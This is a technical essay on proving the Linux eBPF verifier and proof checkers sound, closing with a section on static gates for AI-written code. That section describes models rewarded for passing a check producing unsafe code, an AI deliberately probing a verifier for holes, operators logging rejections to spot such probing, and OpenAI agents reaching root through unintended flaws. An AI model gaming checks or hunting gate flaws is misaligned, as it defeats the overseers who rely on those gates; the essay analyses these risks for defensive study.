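A test covers the values it happens to use, but a proof can cover all of them. Researchers at Rutgers University built Agni, a tool that proves the verifier's rules for numbers sound. For AND, the statement to prove is:

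```
for every value x that record A allows
and every value y that record B allows:
    the record that the rule computes from A and B allows (x AND y)
```

Agni derives the rule from the kernel's C code, so nobody has to copy it by hand. It then uses a solver to search for a counterexample, meaning two records and two values for which the statement fails. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule is correct for every input. For the faulty rule in Linux 5.10, a counterexample would be two registers whose lower halves are exactly 5 and 1.

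To add two unsigned ranges, for example, the verifier adds their lowest values and their highest values. If either sum exceeds 64 bits, the processor's result can wrap around to a small number, so the verifier records that the register may hold any value. If a developer had forgotten this case, the solver would return two numbers whose sum wraps as a counterexample.

When Agni first checked recent kernels in this way, several rules failed. Vishwanathan et al., who presented the tool in 2023, found that the kernel nevertheless avoided the errors. Every rule ends with a shared step in which the summaries of a register tighten one another, and the rules failed only on records that this step never produces. The team therefore limited the check to records that had passed through the step, and Agni then proved the recent versions sound. Where a check still fails, Agni tries to construct a short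 eBPF program in which the record doesn't match the real value, so developers can see that the error matters in practice.

Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) report the results of four years of this work in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*. Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19. Developers had unknowingly fixed them in later versions through patches written for other reasons.

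Six rules, the 64-bit and 32-bit forms of AND, OR and XOR, remained unsound when taken alone. For example, the OR rule could fail when the signed range of r1 excluded negative numbers but its unsigned range and tristate number still allowed every value. Because neither input could be negative, the old rule copied the two ends of the unsigned result into the signed range. Those ends could be 0 and 2^64 − 1, which is −1 as a signed number, so the new range ran from 0 to −1 and contained no value. In a real kernel, the shared step would have prevented this by first using the signed range to tighten the other two summaries.

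These errors were harmless as long as the shared step stayed the same, but developers kept changing it. The errors also made the proofs slow. Agni had to check each rule and the shared step as one large formula, because the rule was correct only in that combination. Checking one kernel took a few hours for versions before 5.19 and 36 hours for 5.19. From 6.4 onwards, the solver ran for weeks without finishing.

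Shachnai and colleagues repaired the six rules so that each is sound by itself. Agni could then prove each rule separately from the shared step, which only has to ensure that its output allows every value its input allows. This split let Agni check every kernel version up to 6.8, which was then the latest, and the kernel's developers accepted the repairs. By 2026 the Rutgers group had extended the proofs to a test release of Linux 7.1.

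Agni's speed mattered because a few kernel developers were already running it on new changes to how the verifier tracks numbers, and a proof that takes weeks comes too late to influence a review. Maintainers also seem to value proofs. When the same group offered a faster way to multiply tristate numbers and proved it correct, the developers cared more about the proof than the speed. Linux has used that method since version 5.14.

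Agni proves the rules for numbers and comparisons correct, but its proof depends on the solver, its translation of the C code and its description of what each eBPF instruction does. It does not cover pointer types, the descriptions of kernel functions, pruning or the compilers. Most of the verifier faults that Chen and colleagues sampled were therefore outside its scope, as were the two pruning flaws of 2026, CVE-2026-43009 and CVE-2026-53081. Sun and Su found errors even in the range analysis, which earlier work had verified. They point out that a formal statement may be incomplete or may no longer match the code.

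### What the proofs did not say about dead branches

The contradictory ranges that affected the verifier for more than three years are an example of an incomplete statement. Agni's condition for a comparison requires the new record to allow every value that satisfies the old record and takes the branch. No value takes a branch that can never run, so the condition holds there whatever the rule computes. Vishwanathan and colleagues found that other proofs of the verifier made the same assumption, and fuzzers that rely on run-time checks cannot detect the problem either, because the branch never runs.

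Their repair uses the gap to find branches that can never run. When the verifier narrows a record for a branch, the proven rule keeps every real value that could take that branch. If the narrowed record is empty, no value can take the branch and the verifier can drop it. This requires a test that detects every empty record, and the verifier's old test missed some.

Checking 2^64 candidates one by one would take too long, so the new test first combines the ranges, which leaves at most 12 pairs of intervals, one for the upper half of the register and one for the lower. For each pair, it uses the function that finds the next number fitting a tristate number, which takes the same time for any input. The team proved that function correct for all 64-bit inputs with a solver, and for registers of any width in Lean, a proof assistant. They developed the Lean proofs with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, an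 AI model. Lean checks each step regardless of who wrote it, but people still have to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

The team tested the full check in several ways:

- **Past bugs.** It removed the contradictions in all five historical cases they tried, each of which developers had fixed with a separate patch.
- **Long dead branches.** The older method exceeded the limit of one million instructions on a dead loop of 350,000 rounds. With the check, the verifier finished after ten.
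- **Safe programs.** It accepted five harmless test programs that the older method rejected because of code that never runs.
- **Ordinary programs.** On 5,563 test configurations from the kernel and from Cilium, it reached the same verdict as the existing verifier every time.

That last result is reassuring about side effects but says little about rare inputs, for which the evidence is the proof.

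### Verifiers designed for proof

Agni's developers have to keep up with code that others write for other purposes. A different approach is to design a checker that is easier to reason about from the start, but simplicity alone is not enough. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in a proof checker of about 5,000 lines that another team had built for the kernel.

| Checker | What its developers proved | What remains trusted | Deployed use |
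|---|---|---|---|
| PREVAIL, for eBPF | No machine-checked proof; the design follows an established theory | The whole program and its description of kernel functions | Microsoft's eBPF for Windows |
| Klein and Nipkow's verifier, for Java | Every accepted program in their model of Java is type-safe | The model, the proof assistant, the generated code | None in the main Java virtual machines |
| RockSalt, for Native Client | Accepted machine code stays in its sandbox in a model of the processor | The model, a hand translation into C, the C compiler, the surrounding runtime | None in Chrome |
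| Watt's checker, for WebAssembly | It accepts exactly the functions that the typing rules allow | The formal copy of the rules, the proof assistant, the generated code | None in browsers |

Gershuni, Amit and colleagues presented PREVAIL in 2019, in *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*. It merges the states of paths that meet, as Java's older verifier does, but loses less information because it also records differences between variables. In the earlier example of two buffers, each with its own length, the length minus the buffer's size is 0 on both paths, so that record survives the merge. In the 2019 tests, PREVAIL rejected no more safe programs than Linux did, and it could check programs with loops, which Linux refused at the time.

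PREVAIL does not track individual bits, so it avoids contradictions between ranges and tristate numbers but, as Vishwanathan and colleagues note, loses precision. It is based on abstract interpretation, a theory that sets out conditions under which a verifier's summary of possible values never omits a value that can occur. Nobody has proved that PREVAIL's code meets those conditions. One fuzzing project found five bugs in PREVAIL and the virtual machine that Microsoft's system pairs with it. Linux has kept its own verifier.

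For Java, Gerwin Klein and Tobias Nipkow's *Verified Bytecode Verifiers* (2003) used Isabelle to prove the data-flow algorithm correct for a large subset of the Java virtual machine. They first proved a general result, that the algorithm stops and gives a correct answer if types can become more general only a limited number of times and a more general input never produces a more specific output. Then they showed that their rules for Java's instructions meet these conditions and that a program that satisfies the rules can't cause a type error when it runs. They also proved the one-pass method with type tables correct, years before Java 6 adopted a version of it.

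A proof of this kind would have exposed Sohr's flaw of 1999. It must show that each step of a running program leads to a state the verifier has checked. This requires listing every instruction that can come next, and the proof fails if the list omits the exception handler. But Klein and Nipkow proved their own verifier correct, not Sun's, and their model left out large parts of Java, such as the class loaders behind several of the worst flaws.

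RockSalt, which Morrisett, Tan and colleagues published in 2012, applied the idea to machine code. Google's Native Client relied on a checker that enforced a few strict rules. A program may not contain certain instructions, such as those that call the operating system. It may jump to a computed address only after rounding that address down to a multiple of 32, and no instruction may cross one of those multiples. These rules let the checker confirm, by reading the code from start to end, that no jump will land in the middle of an instruction.

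x86 code is hard to check because its instructions vary in length and have many special cases. RockSalt's developers described the permitted instructions as patterns and generated the tables that recognise them. They proved in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, that accepted code can't leave its own regions of memory. The proof is about a model of the processor, so they also compared the model with real processors on large numbers of instructions. RockSalt was smaller and faster than Google's own checker. Google did not adopt it in Chrome, and later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly.

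Of the systems here, only WebAssembly has a machine-checked soundness proof for its official rules. Watt's checker connects those rules to an algorithm, but browsers use their own validators, written for speed, and the type confusion in V8 arose in such code.

Wasmtime's developers nevertheless use verified code in their tests. WasmRef-Isabelle, which Watt and others published in 2023, is an interpreter proved to follow WebAssembly's formal rules. Wasmtime's fuzzing system runs generated modules on both Wasmtime and this interpreter and compares the results, so it can catch wrong values that don't cause a crash. The comparison covers only programs that both can run and only the processors used for testing.

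## Programs that carry their own proofs

Agni and RockSalt prove properties of a checker, but the checker must still work out why each program is safe. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University introduced proof-carrying code, which shifts that work to the program's author. The author sends the program with a machine-checkable proof that it is safe, called a certificate, and the host only has to check the certificate.

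### Hard to find, easy to check

The method depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Similarly, it takes a while to find the two factors of 8,633 but only one multiplication to confirm that they are 89 and 97. In Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, the kernel first publishes a safety policy, the rules that every program must obey. The program's author then proves that the program obeys them and attaches the proof to the machine code. The kernel needs neither cryptography nor a trusted third party, because it doesn't matter who wrote the program or the proof. If an attacker changes the program so that it breaks the policy, no valid proof for it exists.

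Necula and Lee (1996) tried the method on network packet filters, which they wrote by hand in assembly language for DEC's Alpha processor. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without run-time checks. These filters were faster than ones built with the Berkeley Packet Filter, the ancestor of eBPF. According to Lee (1996), their simple theorem prover needed 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof for a filter, and sometimes it could not finish until the programmer added a new fact about arithmetic.

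Java 6 later divided the work in a similar way, and its StackMapTable is a modest kind of certificate.

### Two writes that always fit

The eBPF verifier often rejects safe programs because its analysis is too coarse. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that stores two stack traces (lists of the functions running at a given moment) one after the other in an 800-byte buffer.

A kernel function writes each trace. It takes a starting position and a maximum length, and returns the number of bytes it wrote or a negative error code. The program first calls the function with the start of the buffer and a maximum of 800 bytes, and stops if the result is negative. Otherwise, it calls the function again to write the second trace directly after the first, with the remaining space as the maximum length.

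| Bytes in the first trace | Start of the second write | Maximum length | Furthest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Verifier's record: 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 | 1,600 |

The second write can't pass byte 800, because a later start always comes with a shorter length. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each register. It adds the two ranges, gets 0 to 1,600, and rejects the program. It also tracks registers that differ by a constant, but that doesn't help here because the start and length have a constant sum.

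The kernel's developers could extend the verifier to track such relations, or build a solver into the kernel. Cai and colleagues consider both impractical because they would take too long to run and need too much extra code. Certificates instead keep the difficult reasoning outside the kernel.

*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) went further than BCF later did, proposing that user space should prove programs safe and the kernel should check the proofs. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs were very large and that the team gave up the project. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, lets developers verify more kinds of program but requires them to annotate their C code. A special compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode, where a small checker confirms the proof.

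### From a failed check to a formula

Hao Sun, of ETH Zurich, presented a third approach at the Linux Plumbers Conference in 2024. Sun and Zhendong Su published it in 2025 as the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). The kernel's verifier works as before, and asks for a proof only when it would otherwise reject the program. In *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, the covering letter for the kernel patches, Sun (2025) describes the procedure:

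1. The verifier goes back from the failed check and finds the part of the path that affects it.
2. It follows that part again, with a symbol for each unknown value. It records every calculation exactly and notes the condition of every branch taken.
3. It builds a formula which states that the program takes this path and the check fails.
4. It pauses and passes the formula to user space. There, a solver named cvc5 looks for values that make the formula true. If none exist, the solver produces a refutation, which is a proof of that fact.
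5. The kernel checks the refutation, tightens its record accordingly, and continues.

For the program with two stack traces, let s be the number of bytes in the first trace. The formula is:

```
path condition:  0 ≤ s ≤ 800
safety check:    start + (800 − s) ≤ 800
formula:         path condition AND NOT safety check
```

Here `start` is the position of the second write. It equals `s`, but the certificate has to prove this because eBPF converts the number from 32 bits to 64 and back. The whole certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

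| Steps | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 is not less than 800 |
| 1–2 | s + (800 − s) = 800 |
| 3–22 | start = s, despite the conversions |
| 23–24 | start + (800 − s) = 800, so the write ends at byte 800 |
| 25–29 | The write does not end after byte 800 |
| 30–31 | The write ends after byte 800 (assumed, from the formula) |
| 32 | Contradiction |

No value of s makes the formula true, so the write always fits and the verifier can accept it. Proofs can be much longer for questions that look just as simple. In another of Sun's examples, a register can hold only 0 or −134, and the program tests whether it holds −136. The proof that the test never succeeds has 715 steps.

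BCF let the kernel accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked even the largest in about three seconds.

Sun argued that the checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier. Anyone who adds a field to the verifier's abstract state has to consider its effect on every instruction, on pruning, and perhaps on liveness and precision tracking. The checker reads a proof once from start to end, applying one of 50 rules at each step, and developers can understand or add a rule without considering the others. The kernel also doesn't need to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code, because the checker, which has about 5,000 lines, examines its output.

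Cai and Santosh Nagarakatte's Proof-Carrying BPF (2026) moves the solver's work to compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, produces all the certificates, and stores them in the program file. Both systems still depend on a certificate checker in the kernel.

### Thirteen bugs in 5,000 lines

An error in a proof checker can do more damage than an error in one of the verifier's range rules. A wrong range affects the registers that depend on it, but a checker that accepts a false statement can accept a refutation of any formula, because anything follows from a false statement.

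In November 2026 Cai and colleagues reported 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which they found while writing a formal description of it.

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without a check | 1 | An equation that the certificate simply states |
| Rules that allow false conclusions | 6 | A rule that reorders the parts of a joined number, although their order matters |
| Missing checks on what a step refers to | 4 | A reference to a term that does not exist |
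| Errors in memory use | 2 | A list with room for 64 entries and a limit of 128 |

The first bug affects proof steps that equate two expressions by cancelling like terms, and steps where the solver used a rewrite rule that isn't in the checker's table. In both cases, BCF's checker logged a warning but still recorded the equation as a fact, so it could accept 0 = 1 as true. On 361 program files from BCF's own evaluation, the checker accepted 7.2 per cent of the proof steps this way.

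One of them was step 1 of the stack-trace certificate, which establishes that the start and the length add up to 800. The checker therefore accepted without proof the fact that the verifier had been unable to work out. Tests with genuine certificates could not reveal the problem, because cvc5 normally produces only true equations.

One of the faulty rules replaces a comparison of two products with a simpler condition that contains no multiplication:

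```
y × a < x × a

is equivalent to

y ≠ x  AND  a ≠ 0  AND  (y < x and a > 0 are both true or both false)
```

This is correct for ordinary integers, since multiplying by a positive number keeps the order and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. But a register has a fixed number of bits, and a product that needs more loses its highest bits. The rule is therefore safe only if the computer multiplies wider copies of the numbers, with as many bits as the two factors combined. BCF's checker allowed copies that were no wider than the originals.

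Suppose y is 64, x is 0 and a is 2, all signed 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127.

| | Products in 8 bits | Products in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 2 | −128 | 128 |
| 0 × 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the first product less than the second? | Yes | No |
| Is the simpler condition true? | No, because 64 < 0 is false and 2 > 0 is true | No, for the same reason |

With 16 bits, the rule correctly equates two false statements, but with 8 bits it equates a true statement with a false one. Cai and colleagues used this error to build a 13-step certificate that reaches a contradiction without using the formula it is supposed to refute. BCF's checker therefore accepted the certificate for every formula, even one that is always true. The researchers also confirmed in a running kernel that the checker accepts forged certificates. An unsafe program could use one to pass a bounds check that it should fail.

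Two other bugs weaken Sun's argument that the rules are independent. The rule that two different constants are unequal also accepted lists, and another rule could produce an equation between two lists. Each error was harmless alone, but together they could let a certificate refute x = y, which is true whenever the two values match. The rules work on the same terms, so a developer who reads them one at a time can miss such a combination.

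No single method found all the bugs. Cai and colleagues found two when they could not prove a rule correct, and fuzzing later found both again. Fuzzing also found five others, two of which they had missed when reading the code. They found the remaining six by comparing the C code with the formal description.

### Keel

Cai and colleagues built a replacement named Keel, which accepts the same certificates and fits into the kernel at the same points. They first wrote the checker as a program in Lean, without any concern for how the kernel manages memory. They then proved this statement about it:

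```
if the checker accepts a certificate for a formula,
then the formula is false for all values of its variables
```

For each of the 50 rules, the proof shows that if the earlier conclusions follow from the formula, the rule's new conclusion does too. An accepted certificate ends in a contradiction, so that contradiction follows from the formula, and no values can make the formula true.

The rewrite rules are entries in a table, and each of the 164 entries has its own proof. Developers can add a rule by proving only the new entry correct. The team tested this by adding 13 rules, which took 633 lines of Lean and no change to any C function. The proof of the product rule failed until the team added a condition that the copies must be wide enough, which means 16 bits in the 8-bit example.

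The kernel cannot run Lean programs, so the team also wrote the checker in a small subset of C, whose meaning they defined inside Lean. They proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. They also proved that it never triggers undefined behavior and that it frees all the memory it uses, even if a memory allocation fails partway through. A 268-line program then prints it as ordinary C.

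A correct checker could still let an attacker stall the kernel. Suppose a certificate defines each term as the sum of the previous term with itself. After 40 such lines, the last term stands for a sum of about a trillion parts, and a checker that wrote it out in full would never finish in practice. Keel therefore sets separate limits on time and memory, each proportional to the size of the input. It counts any work that depends on the input against these limits before doing it, and rejects the certificate if either would be exceeded. The team proved that no run can exceed the limits, and no certificate in their tests was rejected for reaching them.

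| | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Program files loaded, of 1,588 | 1,226 | the same 1,226 |
| Stored certificates accepted, of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
| Forged certificates | accepted | rejected |
| Peak memory for the median certificate | 10 KB | 13 KB |
| Lines of C | 5,535 | 6,616 |

Keel also checked certificates inside the kernel 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall, and twice as fast for the slowest 1.4 per cent. Much of the gain comes from storing each term only once, which lets Keel test whether two terms are equal by comparing two index numbers, while BCF's checker has to compare the terms part by part. Users would hardly notice the difference, because the solver and the verifier take up nearly all of a program's load time.

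The team also ran both checkers on 64 million altered certificates. Keel didn't crash, hang or leak memory on any of them. These runs add little to the proofs, but they test some of the proofs' assumptions, such as that the printed C code behaves as defined in Lean.

The drawback is that the proofs are about ten times as long as the C code. Showing that the C version matches the Lean version took 52,398 lines, and proving the limits on time and memory took another 12,863. AI tools helped write the proofs, and Lean can recheck everything in under six minutes.

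### What Keel still trusts

Keel's guarantee depends on the formula that the eBPF verifier gives it. If the verifier recorded a 700-byte buffer as having 800 bytes, the formula for the two stack traces would use the wrong size. Keel would correctly accept a refutation of that formula, and the program could write 100 bytes past the end of the buffer.

Building the formula is complicated. Sun's first set of patches changes about 1,400 lines in the verifier's main file, and Keel's proofs cover none of them. The new code searches backwards for the instructions that affect a register, as precision tracking does. That kind of search misread an atomic instruction in CVE-2026-43009, and a similar mistake here could put the wrong value into a formula.

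Keel also relies on the C compiler, the program that prints the C code, and its own descriptions of C, register arithmetic, and the seven kernel functions it calls. The rest of the kernel depends on the same compiler, and the team checked Keel's description of C against an established formal one.

BCF also does less than Necula and Lee's original method, which required a proof that the whole program obeys the policy. BCF requires a proof only after the verifier's analysis has failed, so anything the verifier accepts by mistake never reaches the proof checker. Certificates used this way reduce false rejections, but they cannot prevent the verifier's existing false acceptances, and they add a new place where false acceptances can occur.

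Sun has suggested that user space could supply the abstract states for the start of each loop and for the points where paths meet, and the kernel would only confirm that they cover every case. This could make the verifier simpler, because it could go through the program once, without liveness or precision tracking. The proposal, which Sun describes as future work, would extend Java's StackMapTable approach from types to numbers.

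### Neither is in the mainline kernel

There is no sign that BCF or Keel has entered the mainline kernel, the official version from which Linux distributions build their own. On 6 November 2025, Sun posted the first 17 BCF patches, which enable it only for privileged users, as a request for comments and planned three more sets. Eight days later, Starovoitov (2025), one of eBPF's maintainers, replied, "This is not a review yet". He asked why BCF's repository held about 1,500 program files when the paper reported 512, and which gaps in the verifier the failures revealed.

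Sun (2025) answered that many of the 1,588 files were compiled from the same source code with different settings, and that removing duplicates left 512. In a second reply, Sun (2025) traced further failures to relations between registers that the verifier did not track. To test Keel, Cai and colleagues had to add BCF's patches to a test release of Linux 6.19 themselves.

Other designs are still competing with BCF. A talk listed for October in the programme of the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) proposed another form of proof-carrying verification for eBPF. One of its open questions was whether developers can maintain a shared safety policy, which Necula and Lee's method already required the kernel to publish.

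## What the record predicts for static checks on AI-written code

Necula and Lee's kernel could run code from an untrusted source because it checked the proof that came with it. Some researchers want to treat code from powerful AI systems the same way. An AI would write the code, and a small checker that people trust would decide whether it may run.

### The proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expect that people will be unable to follow how a very capable AI finds its answers, but argue that people don't need to. A short program can check a proof, and the check is equally reliable whether an honest or a hostile system found the proof. They therefore want AI systems to produce proof-carrying code that meets requirements written by people, and hardware that refuses to run anything without a valid proof. They believe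 this is the only way to guarantee that people keep control of AI that matches human abilities.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a more general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's output affects the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the output meets the specification if the world model is right.

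They also allow weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a programme along these lines in 2024, led by Dalrymple.

Each part has a counterpart in the eBPF verifier, whose recorded bugs include failures of both the world model and the checker. The world model failed in CVE-2017-16995, where the verifier described one instruction incorrectly. In CVE-2022-23222 the description was adequate, but the checker code that applied it had an incomplete list of pointer types.

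One can fairly object that bytecode verifiers are a poor stand-in for the proposed checks, since Java's and eBPF's verifiers grew for years without a complete formal specification. The closest existing relatives of those checks are WebAssembly's validator, whose rules have a soundness proof, and Keel, whose C code has one too. The record shows how checkers fail when people build them in the ordinary way, and there is little experience of a fully proven checker in wide use. But a proof helps only with the layers it covers. The V8 type confusion of 2024, for example, arose in a browser's implementation of WebAssembly's proven rules.

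### Gates that AI-written code already meets

Most static gates that AI-written code meets today are those that people's code already had to pass, such as compilers, type checkers and the eBPF verifier. Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, combined several of them to translate existing eBPF programs from C into Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. They treat the language model that does the translating as untrusted. Their system works in six stages:

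1. The model translates the C program into Rust, using a library named Aya.
2. The Rust compiler and the kernel's verifier check the result, and their error messages go back to the model, which tries again.
3. A static analyser rejects translations that avoid Aya's safe functions.
4. The system runs the bytecode of both programs with symbols in place of unknown inputs.
5. A solver searches for an input on which the two programs return different values, leave different data in their maps or send different output.
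6. If the solver finds one, the system decides whether the translation is wrong, which sends it back for repair, or the original has a bug, which it reports.

The solver proved the translations of 109 of the 115 programs equivalent to the originals. Three more received partial proofs, and three were too large for the analysis to finish.

Zheng and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, in which a model must repair a program that the eBPF verifier has rejected. The repaired program must pass the verifier and then pass tests of its behavior. The AI-written proofs behind Keel must pass Lean's checks. OpenAI instructs its model to run static checks on the Linux kernel patches it writes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, but the company's security researchers also review each patch before it goes to the kernel's developers.

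| What the AI writes | What has to accept it | What acceptance establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Translated eBPF programs | Compiler, eBPF verifier, static analyser, solver | The same behaviour as the old program, under stated conditions |
| Repaired eBPF programs | eBPF verifier, then tests | The verifier's rules, and the right behaviour on the tested inputs |
| Proofs about Keel | Lean | The theorem exactly as people stated it |
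| Kernel patches | Static checks, then people | The reviewers' judgement that the patch works |

Every row that concerns a running program has a second check after the static gate, or a richer gate than the verifier alone.

### Three kinds of author

The chance that unsafe code gets through a gate depends on what the code's author is trying to do. An AI may simply make mistakes. Its training or search may reward it for passing the gate. Or it may deliberately look for programs that the gate wrongly accepts, on its own initiative or because someone told it to.

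The record is fairly encouraging for an AI that makes mistakes. Most of the verifier rejections that Zheng and colleagues reproduced were caused by real faults in the program's source. Accidental errors also seem unlikely to trigger a flaw in the verifier. Syzkaller's long run on one kernel detected no verifier fault, though Sun and Su's generated programs did expose some. An AI that writes many unusual programs would probably also cause the verifier to record some wrong information about them, but most of these errors would do no harm because the program never relies on that information.

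An AI rewarded for passing a check can write unsafe code that passes it, even without bad intent. The model in Dasu and colleagues' system has to satisfy the compiler and the verifier. Rust code can pass both while bypassing Aya's protections, for example by reading raw memory or ignoring a function's error result, so the researchers had to add the analyser.

The search matters because it can find the gate's rare errors. Suppose a gate accepts every safe program and one in 10,000 unsafe programs, and a search submits a million candidates and keeps whatever the gate accepts. If all the candidates are unsafe, the search keeps about 100 of them.

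| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Safe candidates | 900,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe candidates | 100,000 | 999,000 |
| Unsafe candidates that the gate accepts | 10 | about 100 |
| Unsafe share of all accepted programs | about 0.001% | about 9% |

The gate is the same in both columns. On the hard task the model rarely finds a safe answer, so the gate's few mistakes make up a large share of the programs it accepts. Training can increase that share, because a model rewarded for an unsafe program will produce similar ones more often.

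The bug record offers the least evidence about AI models as authors of code. Their closest human counterpart is the developer who rewrites a program until the verifier accepts it, and nobody has measured how often this leads the verifier to accept an unsafe program.

The record is mainly evidence about people who deliberately look for flaws in verifiers. Sohr, Last Stage of Delirium, Horn and Paul all looked for programs that a verifier should have refused, and fuzzing teams automated the search. The number of known flaws therefore reflects how hard people looked, and AI changes how much effort it takes anyone to look.

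### One chance in a million

Suppose each program an AI submits has a one-in-a-million chance of being a false acceptance, and the chances are independent. Over a million submissions, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

```
1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000  ≈  1 − 1/e  ≈  0.63
```

| Submissions | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
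| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The calculation is a useful warning that even a tiny error rate can produce many errors at the scale on which AI can write code. But it is a poor model of a verifier, because a verifier gives the same result on the same program every time, and its errors come from particular rules rather than chance.

The same average rate of one in a million per submission can also arise if there is one chance in 1,000 that the verifier has a hole in its check of some feature, and one in every 1,000 of the AI's programs uses that feature in the dangerous way. The chance of any false acceptance in a million submissions is then only about 0.1 per cent, because most likely there is no hole. If there is one, about 1,000 unsafe programs get through. Rare, separate accidents justify checking samples of accepted code, whereas a shared hole justifies keeping a copy of everything the gate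 has accepted, so that a repaired verifier can check it all again.

If an AI hunts for holes in a verifier, we learn almost nothing from how many programs it submits. Anyone can download the Linux verifier, test programs against a private copy, and submit a single program that they know will pass. Every later program that uses the same hole also passes until someone fixes it.

The best reply is that an operator can deny the AI a private copy of the gate. An AI that works inside a company and can reach the gate only by submitting code has to learn from rejections, which the operator can log. A long run of rejected programs that all test the limits of one rule would be a reason to stop and investigate. This works less well when the gate is public software, which the AI may know in detail from its training.

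### What a hunt costs

OpenAI measured the cost of such a hunt across the whole Linux kernel. In mid-October 2026, its cyber team ran AI agents against the latest kernel, using a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how one group of agents chose code that low-privileged users can reach, a second looked for flaws in it, and others tried to reproduce each suspected flaw and use it to gain root access.

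| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code selected | about 7% of the kernel |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308, within 12 hours |
| Flaws that the agents could reproduce | 1,724, within 30 hours |
| Programs that turned an ordinary user into root | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those programs | 948 |

The run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 for each distinct flaw. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that the selected code had about 2.8 million lines, and that in July an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. If the two runs had a similar scope, the price fell by more than half in three months.

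These are a company's figures about its own unreleased product, and TechRadar said the report reads like "guerilla marketing". The figures do have some outside support. By the end of the ten-day project, the main kernel contained fixes for 61 of the flaws, 43 more fixes were waiting to go in, and 299 further flaws were under public discussion.

None of these accounts breaks the 948 flaws down by part of the kernel, so they don't show whether any were in the eBPF verifier. The agents probably didn't search the verifier thoroughly, because they kept to code that low-privileged users can reach, and since Linux 5.16 the default settings have kept ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. The run is therefore no evidence that the verifier has few flaws.

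It does show that a determined search now costs about 43 cents a line (the total cost divided by the number of lines). At that rate, searching the verifier's 28,000 lines would cost about $12,000. This is only a rough guide, since a verifier's logic may be much harder to analyse than ordinary kernel code. Fuzzers are hampered because a verifier that wrongly accepts a program gives no visible error. That is less of a problem here, because an agent trying to gain root access can check whether it has succeeded.

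The agents were also rewarded for passing a check for root access, and some passed it in a way the researchers had not intended. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that in 20 of these the agent had become root through an unknown flaw other than the one OpenAI had assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check on which flaw each exploit used.

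Defenders can run the same search first. Wasmtime's developers did so in April 2026, and their agents found eleven flaws. But a repair protects only machines that have received it. Ten days after OpenAI's project began, 545 of the 948 flaws had no repair or public discussion, and distributions take further time to ship each repair. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), OpenAI warned that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system should be treated as having root access.

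A gate for AI-written code could be easier to repair than a kernel. Java's verifier ran on millions of computers that Sun did not control, while a company checking its own AI's code may run the gate in one place and update it within an hour. The company would still have to recheck code the gate had already let through, as Fastly had to recompile every customer's module after Cranelift's address error.

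### Programs that pass and still leak

An AI can write harmful code that passes even a bug-free verifier if the verifier's rules allow the harm. Dasu and colleagues describe nine classes of bug in eBPF programs that the verifier accepts. Four of the classes include patterns from verifier CVEs, where accepted programs break memory safety. The other five cover nine bugs that their system found in programs already in use.

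| Program | The mistake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| bashreadline, which logs typed commands | It fills only part of an 84-byte record and sends all of it | Old contents of the kernel's stack reach the user |
| filetop, which reports file activity | It copies 4,096 bytes for a file name that is usually much shorter | About 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory reaches the user |
| biostacks and biosnoop, which trace disk activity | They give the size of an address (8 bytes) instead of the size of the name it points to (16) | The programs cut command names short |
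| BMC, which caches data in the kernel | It returns a code from the wrong list | The kernel drops packets that it should let pass |
| Katran, Meta's load balancer | It assigns a value (=) where it should compare two (==) | The program spoils its own statistics |

The leaks in bashreadline and filetop matter most for security. Linux places its code at a random position in memory each time it starts, which makes other flaws harder to exploit. The leaked bytes contained kernel addresses, which the researchers used to work out that position.

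Checking ranges and pointers, however carefully, would not catch BMC's mistake. The kernel runs some eBPF programs as packets arrive at the network card and others at a later stage called traffic control. Both kinds return a number that determines what the kernel does with the packet.

| Number returned | At the network card | In traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abort with an error | Let the packet pass |
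| 2 | Let the packet pass | Drop the packet |

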